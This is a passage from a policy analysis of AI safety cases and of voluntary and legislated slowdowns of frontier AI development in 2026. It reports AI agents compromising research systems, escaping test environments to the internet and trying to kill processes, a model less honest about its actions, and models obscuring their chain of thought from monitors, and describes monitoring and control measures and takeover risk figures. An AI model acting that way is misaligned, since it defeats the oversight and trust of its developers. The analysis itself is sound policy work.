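
Some of the strongest criticism of safety cases comes from safety specialists. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. Leveson would have them look for ways it could cause an accident.

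The Nimrod disaster is the standard example of a flawed safety case. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared and checked it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. They treated the work as a formality, and BAE handed over its analysis with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the crash.

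Engineers call this "paper safety". An AI company could easily produce it, since it writes the safety case while its finished model is unreleased and competitors are catching up. Critics such as Westover expect the result to be official approval for dangerous work.

Defenders reply that companies can organise the work to counter the bias. OpenAI's dissent report is meant to do this by giving someone the job of proving the case wrong. AISI also wants evidence from red teams, groups who try to break a system's safety measures, but it warns that their failure counts as evidence only if they were capable and had good reason to try. The same condition applies to a dissent report, so an employee who writes one against a run that the company badly wants will need protection for the report to be useful.

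Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming the aircraft was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

It is hard to say whether safety cases work, even where engineers have used them for decades. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they do, although most practitioners believe in them. Major accidents are so rare that a country might need many years of data to see a difference, and by then much else about the industry would have changed.

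Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases but think AI researchers have misunderstood them. In nuclear power or aviation, engineers begin the case before they build anything and keep revising it until the system is scrapped. AI researchers mostly write about a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that passing test flights is only part of the evidence. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read. If AI developers don't follow this method, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust theirs.

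This objection seems right about most of the published sketches, including Model A's case above, which doesn't cover how the company trained the model. OpenAI's guidance answers part of it by requiring a case during training, when the company can still change the model. AI researchers can also reply that some of the established methods don't transfer to frontier models. Feakins and colleagues concede that much of the mathematics engineers use for simpler systems would probably fail on a frontier model.

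They also answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of such evidence, collected from the start, so his complaint applies to the versions AI researchers have been writing. This answer is less convincing because the Nimrod's engineers worked in the established tradition and made the same mistake.

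It is also hard to decide how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues recognise that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm looks infinite and outweighs everything else in the calculation. They suggest the test that British regulators apply to oil platforms, which requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. But if the possible harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, and a company that applied the test strictly would never release anything. Offshore operators avoid this problem because their worst accident is finite, and because the Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most that a worker should normally face. No regulator has set a comparable limit for frontier developers, so each decides for itself how much risk its safety case has to rule out.

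## The case for companies slowing down voluntarily

A frontier developer that doubts its safeguards can slow down before a regulator requires it. It can postpone a training run, withhold a finished model or stop its staff from using one, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic between them did all three. The people who defend these decisions, including some who run the companies, mostly want binding rules as well. But they think safety research needs more time now, and that a company that gives up something valuable to provide that time may persuade others to do the same.

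### Time that competition takes away

Suppose two companies have each found a fault in how their models behave and would need three months to fix it. If only one stops, the other can use those months to win customers and continue its research. Each might prefer that they both stop, but neither wants to stop alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) adds that each company may decide to keep going because it believes it is more careful than its competitors.

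In his September essay, Amodei judged a slowdown by what researchers would do with the extra time. Unlike the weak models of 2023, current ones can deceive people, cheat on tasks and attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is his judgement, as nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety.

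In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its intentions there. Pachocki reported that the method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, are better at manipulating their reasoning, and can do more without writing any. He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

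Pachocki also gave two good arguments against a long pause. Advances in safety have tended to come from advances in capability. For example, OpenAI could only start reading chains of thought once it had built models that reason in words. He also thinks that defenders will need powerful, aligned models to protect computer networks from hostile models. Both arguments still leave room for companies to spend longer on each generation of models.

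### Acting before the law does

A company can stop work on the day it finds a problem, which is faster than a legislature could act. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to his statement as reproduced in an online discussion, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

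Amodei's September plan has three steps. The first, admitting embedded evaluators, is the only one a company can take alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. In the third, those governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In July, employees of AI companies had already published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to pace AI development. Pachocki signed it, so he wanted the government to act even though he has great influence over OpenAI's research himself.

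Defenders of voluntary slowdowns also hope to influence other companies. A company that gives up revenue for safety is easier to believe than one that only claims to value safety more, because a company that didn't care about safety would be less willing to give up the revenue. In his November essay, Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

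The evidence for this is his own account of recruiting. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's dropped promise

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

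Companies then began to make conditional promises. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers wrote similar documents. Under these policies, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and holds back any model whose safeguards are inadequate for its risks. This resembles certification because permission to proceed depends on evidence, but the company writes and grades the tests itself and can change them.

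Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy since 2023, when it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had described in general terms which abilities would require the fourth level, but not the detailed tests meant to give early warning of them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a spokesperson who called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

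In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important commitment. Semafor reported that under the old policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new policy allowed more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

By June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a statement quoted by Felstead. It warned that a company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the deliberation it needs. Five months later, it unilaterally delayed a training run.

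These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The promise Anthropic dropped could have obliged it to stop for years, but it can end a delay it chooses whenever the cost becomes too high. The events of 2026 suggest that companies will accept short pauses they control and resist open-ended ones they must promise in advance. This seriously limits what voluntary slowdowns can achieve if the underlying problems take years to solve.

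### What the companies paused in 2026

| | What stopped | How long | What ended it, or would end it | Work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Safer test environments and wider monitoring | Staff attacked and strengthened the environments |
| **OpenAI, August** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment and of working safeguards | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
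| **Anthropic, summer** | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic's own decision | Alignment and security work |
| **OpenAI, September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repair of the flaws that its tests exposed | AI agents tried to break out of the test environments |
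| **OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra** | Public release | Indefinitely | Better behaviour in a later model | Plans to train the same base model further |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Enough progress on safety and security, in Anthropic's view | Security repairs, and staff moved to safety projects |
| **Anthropic, waiting period** | Use of a new frontier model to develop later ones | 14 days per model | The date | The delay is itself the aim |

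Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model tried to log in to other machines on the company's network and issued a command that could have ended every process it had permission to stop. OpenAI later let employees use the model again under tighter controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, during the summer, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also redesigned its networks so that one breach alone could not give a model internet access, which is close to aviation's ban on single failures. New monitoring software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff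 can't rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause, and that the agents had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, but did not say how much would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August.

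OpenAI's September pause, which began after a model in training gained limited access to the internet, has also ended. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's admission that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw the agents found, in a data compression tool called Brotli that much of the web's software uses, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

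OpenAI's pause in training is a good reply to critics who say that a pause merely lets time pass. Before resuming, OpenAI searched for faults and found real ones, and it might not have searched while training continued. The evidence was still limited, because it mostly concerned the barriers around the models and revealed little about whether the models would try to escape. OpenAI also concluded only that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, so a harder way may exist.

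OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of evidence about the model itself. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman said on television that withholding it was a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety, since any sensible company holds back a product its customers would dislike.

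Anthropic's November delay gave it time for a great deal of safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that count doesn't show how many were serious. It also built highly restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

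### How much a pause slows a company

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and moved it to more secure systems. The Next Web reports that over the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the total allocation dropped by only about 2%.

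The restriction was still useful as a way to keep a dangerous model off poorly secured machines. It was less useful for slowing AI research, because the company mostly moved its computers to other research.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic postponed only pretraining and could keep improving its existing models.

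Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* nevertheless cites investor pressure as a reason the company's waiting period is shorter than Amodei recommends. One day's trading can't settle whether the market approved of the delay, but it makes the delay harder to present as a costly sacrifice. That might encourage other chief executives more than a sacrifice would, since they would prefer to slow down without upsetting their shareholders.

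### Rivals that keep going

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. thezvi thought the release gave Anthropic a clear lead among the most capable models, and proposed that Anthropic reciprocate OpenAI's restraint by holding back larger models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. By late November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI's pause may have encouraged Anthropic's, although Anthropic could have had its own reasons.

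Pausing may also put a company further behind its rivals as AI speeds up research. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a month's pause today gives rivals a lead of about a month. If a rival had AI systems that could do all of its research at three times the present speed, the same pause would let it do three months' worth of research at today's pace. Companies would then lose the most ground by pausing during recursive self-improvement, when Amodei and Pachocki most want them to be careful.

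Rodriguez also criticises a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, under which the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The clause is reasonable in that strict rules at one company protect few people if a reckless rival takes all its customers. But if every company adopted it, the least careful would set the standard for the rest. OpenAI has separately promised to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard. If a rival pulled ahead, OpenAI itself would decide whether to follow the promise or the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

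### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

Companies could deal with competition by pausing together, but an American court might rule that this is an illegal agreement to restrict output, whatever their reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits only agreements that restrain trade, so a company that pauses by itself faces little risk under it.

A more sympathetic court would weigh the pact's benefits against its harm to competition, but safety might not count as a benefit. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

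Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, much larger if the companies sign a formal agreement, and in between if each contracts separately with the same auditor. Binding commitments, notification and penalties for cheating would make the pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

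A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damage it caused. Even if federal officials chose not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefit is clear. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development timetable. Such joint research would be worthwhile, but it would leave each company free to develop AI as fast as it liked.

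Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, instead asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. He invited Altman to support the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry.

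### Checking a pause from outside

Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides whether those conditions are met. Several of the pauses in 2026 had a clear trigger and a stated condition for ending, but each company decided for itself whether it had met that condition. Outsiders could raise doubts but couldn't extend the pause. According to Rodriguez, testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

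Outsiders may not know whether a pause is still in force. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause but didn't announce this until 23 October, so anyone relying on its announcements could have believed for three weeks that the pause was continuing. Monitoring a data centre's electricity use might not have helped either, because OpenAI's total use of computing power barely changed when it restricted Astra in August.

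The repairs are also hard to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Embedded evaluators could verify such fixes and confirm when a training run stopped and restarted. If rivals trusted their reports, Anthropic would have less reason to refuse the joint pause it offered in June, though its lawyers might still advise against signing anything.

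## The case for a slowdown fixed by law

The companies that chose to pause in 2026 resumed when they were satisfied, and outsiders could check very little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original date for starting pretraining, so outsiders can't confirm that the date moved. A law could take decisions about pausing away from the companies. It could also slow them all down without anyone judging whether a particular model is safe, and some researchers want this kind of law now because they don't trust those judgments.

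Westover argues for a slowdown fixed by law in his essay against safety-case-based pacing, under which auditors' verdicts would decide whether a company must stop. Common Dreams credits the essay to both Westover and his colleague Nathan Sheffield.

### Why Westover would not wait for a safety case

Westover thinks it would be a mistake for regulators to rely only on blocking harmful deployments, even if they had a magic box that could predict perfectly whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Someone could steal a dangerous model before its release, or the methods for making it, and deploy a copy. He thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing either.

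He also thinks a gate at the point of danger may act too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake early, even if he knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than he expects. Slowing AI down safely would also take international agreement, which is hard to reach at the last minute.

His other two premises are that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that auditors under commercial pressure would therefore approve weak cases. Vague standards would also let officials favour one company over another.

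Westover concedes that the scheme might instead pause development for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. Because auditors lack a good method, strict ones would halt dangerous models indefinitely and lenient ones would approve models they didn't understand. He expects auditors to be lenient, and thinks the Hugging Face attack and recent security breaches are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

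### How the rules would bind

Westover suggests three rules as stopgaps, which Congress could adopt separately or together. The best known is a six-month lag before companies may use a new model for AI research. Amodei recommends a lag of 60 to 90 days. Under the six-month rule, a model finished in January could start helping researchers in July. If their work produced a better model in September, that one couldn't help until the following March. Each round of AI improving AI would therefore take more than six months, however fast the models worked.

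AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests a nine-month lag before a company's researchers can use each new model. It notes that a lag slows progress most when AI is contributing most to research, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose the lag. The public would also get each model before the researchers do, and a misaligned model would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage its successor's training.

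The second rule would ban companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. It would grow stricter with time, since by January 2028 researchers would be working with models at least two years old. Tech Trenches recounts that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. A six-month lag would have let Anthropic's researchers use that model by December, but the January cut-off probably wouldn't have.

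The third rule would cap what companies spend on computing for AI research, either at zero or at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. The August proposal would instead set minimum shares of computing power for other uses. A company with a million chips might have to devote 70% of them to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 50,000 for making its models more capable.

Auditors can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, so the AI Futures Project would have companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that used the share to improve its products would fund the work alone and share the results with its competitors. The project would start with a 5% share, small enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it.

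Companies could evade the minimum share reserved for customers by paying another firm to generate training data, so they would have to agree not to buy such data or train on what their customers type. Auditors with the same access as trusted employees would check that they complied. If the customers' share were 100%, frontier training would stop and existing products would stay on sale, but engineers could still make those products more efficient to run.

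Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a cruder limit in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would restrict the total supply of computing power, but not how much of it companies could use for research.

### Banning superintelligence

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that wording might cover some models already on sale. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

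A new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Casar says in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that the bill would also halt AI's capacity to develop new AI. This is stricter than making each model wait six months.

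Development of other advanced AI would pause until the department had written its rules and set up a review process. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). So for AI short of superintelligence, the bill pauses development only until certification can begin. If officials took five years to write the rules, the pause would last five years, whatever researchers learned about safety in the meantime.

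Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even if a later Congress passed it, President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, could veto it.

In the longer term, Westover wants an international ban on powerful AI until there is a science of building it safely. One model is an agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify that nobody exceeded the limit. It would also prohibit research towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

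### Earlier gates and earlier brakes

Westover's points about theft and late braking are strong objections to a gate at deployment, but regulators can put gates earlier. In its September guidance, OpenAI already asks for a safety document before a frontier reinforcement learning run. A law could also forbid a company to train a model until it showed that thieves couldn't steal it. This wouldn't protect ideas that researchers develop in small experiments before a large run. A cap on research computing would leave thieves fewer new ideas to take, though it wouldn't make those ideas harder to steal.

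Westover admits that weak security isn't clearly a reason to pause now, because companies might do better to continue until their models can help secure their systems, and then pause.

Slowing down early is similarly open to doubt, because time may be worth more later. felipecalerof suggests in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that alignment research may achieve the most when AI is close to dangerous capabilities, when researchers can run experiments on the faults that worry them and have better AI to help. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant limit on computing power for research would gain most of its extra time while models were still relatively weak, "the opposite of what we want". It predicts that a lag would do better, since it would slow progress more at higher levels of capability.

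The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would therefore first set thresholds for automated AI research. If the research passed them, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to safer work. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, two of the institute's researchers, Fist and Khan, want the government to prepare now by taking steps it would have little reason to regret if the risks proved overblown.

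But a government that waits for AI to pass a threshold may change its mind before then, or more dangerous abilities may arrive while it debates whether AI has passed it. In August, the AI Futures Project's staff disagreed about whether to slow AI sharply at once, but they all favoured trying a moderate slowdown, partly so that officials could learn how to carry one out.

### What a fixed rule would miss

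A lag is comparatively easy to verify, because an auditor needs to know only when the company finished a model and what its staff have used it for. But companies keep retraining the same base model, so the law would have to say whether an update restarts the lag. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. Tech Trenches raises this problem about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety and security work but lets Anthropic decide which work qualifies.

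A slowdown fixed by law would delay a well-behaved model as long as a deceptive one, and a company could sell either to the public on the day it finished training. Westover still wants governments to use risk assessment in broader judgements about the pace of AI.

The AI Futures Project recognised in August that good safety cases would allow a more precise response. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, it would make more sense to withdraw that model than to slow everyone's research. The project's best guess at an ideal system was a legal limit on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors. Westover disagrees mostly about timing, because he doubts that anyone can yet assess the risk well enough.

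Even the August proposal's example of such a limit was very high. It assumed that developing AI at full speed carried a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the United States could cut this to about 40% while staying ahead of China. It limited each of three companies to roughly a 1% risk of takeover per month. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The project itself compared this with the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft.

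OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, which already gives some support to Westover's claim that weak cases will pass. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* likewise argues that developers of the most dangerous models may go ahead without adequate proof of safety.

Companies can put pressure on legislators as well as auditors. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, complained that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models, Common Dreams reports. Lobbyists could also weaken a lag before it became law. Once Congress had passed it, though, officials would have less room to favour one company, and a violation would be easier to prove than an auditor's bias. This is the best reason to prefer a fixed rule while the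 methods for assessing models are poor.

### Weighing a year of delay

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) estimates how much a year's delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points or more.

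For humanity's long-term survival, he weighs delay against other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He puts their combined risk of ending civilisation's prospects at about 0.1% a year, so delay needs to achieve much less to be worthwhile by this test. He thinks the first few years of extra alignment research would easily pass both tests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering only people now alive, uses an annual death risk of 2.5%. If a year of research cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, the delay would be worthwhile on Carlsmith's figures but not on Bostrom's. Neither man can say how fast the risk would fall, and both calculations assume a well-run pause, in which development stops and restarts at the right times.

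Because the benefit of a slowdown depends on how fast safety improves, Carlsmith wants standards that companies can realistically meet at each new level of capability, rather than a single long pause. Within one country, he would make it illegal for a company to proceed unless a neutral third party certified that it had met the standards. He agrees with Westover that AI needs restraint, but his law would rely on the kind of evidence that Westover distrusts.

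### If China keeps going

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him saying "whoever wins AI, wins". It also reports that China's foreign ministry responded to American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition".

The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and adopting American methods, so they would slow down too. A lag would use up less of the lead than a complete halt, and the government could lift it if China got close. If companies used the time to prevent theft, the lead at the most dangerous levels of capability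 might grow. These are the project's estimates, and a government that misjudged the lead might not notice its mistake in time to recover it.

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling companies or countries to stop alone. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he argues that stopping alone may improve the odds of a global pause but leave humanity worse off if none follows. thezvi replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Alexander's objection is weaker against a temporary lag, because American companies would still be competing.

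Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals must race. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Racing reduces the risk if the rival is racing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is holding back, so in that case your country has good reason to hold back too. This works only if both governments believe the danger is real, and Trump has dismissed such fears.

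If no agreement is possible, Westover thinks the United States should sabotage China's AI development to gain more time for safety. Carlsmith warns that attacks on another country's AI projects could start a war between great powers. He also worries that enforcing restraint worldwide could concentrate too much power in one country or coalition.

An agreement would be hard to enforce even if both countries joined. Inspectors can find large data centres, but a small team improving its algorithms is much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The pause might slow those improvements, while AI that automates research might speed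 them up. Carlsmith thinks a treaty limiting computing power could hold for at least a few years, but doubts that one could last for decades.

A treaty that stopped frontier AI development outright might be easier to agree on than one that let development resume after a safety review. To judge an American company's safety case, international inspectors might need to see its most valuable methods, and the US government would fear that some inspectors would pass them to the Chinese government. A ban avoids this dispute at first, but the dispute would return as soon as any signatory wanted to resume development.

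## Proposals that join a waiting period to an evidence test

A fixed lag lets researchers start using a deceptive model once the time is up, while a pure evidence test lets them start as soon as an auditor approves the model, perhaps after a hurried week of testing. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would combine the two. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on capability that would rise only when developers showed that their safeguards were good enough.

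### Amodei's five principles as a procedure

Amodei calls his five principles an early outline of legislation. Mynavi News, a Japanese site, reports that they would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of their wording, which shows roughly what a company would have to do.

Before training a new frontier model, the company assesses the risks, including whether it can align, monitor and secure the model. It assesses the risks again before its staff begin using the model. A government agency, or an outside organisation that the government licenses, also tests the model. If the risk to the public is unacceptable, officials can block training, internal use or release, following a set procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei's June proposal had concentrated on blocking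 releases. Embedded evaluators check throughout that the company's safeguards are adequate and work as it describes.

For the first 60 to 90 days, the company may not use the new model to make later frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The fifth principle ties safety standards to capability, so officials could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

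| Principle | Date or evidence | What would hold the model back |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Evidence from the company | A missing assessment, but not necessarily a worrying one |
| **Testing and auditing** | Evidence from outside testers | Officials decide that the risk is unacceptable |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Neither, though they supply and check evidence | Nothing directly |
| **Waiting period** | A date, which an agency may postpone | The time left to run, for research on later models only |
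| **Standards tied to capability** | Evidence that safeguards match the model's abilities | The model falls short and officials act |

Two of the principles let officials block a model, but they differ in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the testing principle, as in Amodei's June proposal, a model would probably go ahead if the testers were unsure about it. Under the fifth principle, Congress could require the company to show that it has met a standard, and a lack of evidence would then count against the model. This part of the scheme is the closest to certification, and its strictness would depend on how legislators worded the standards.

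The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model in small steps might never have to wait.

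The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day trial is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of recursive self-improvement and the level of capability that worries him. Six 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks, and six 90-day waits to about a year and a half. Even the longer total overstates the time gained, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

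### OpenAI's movable limits

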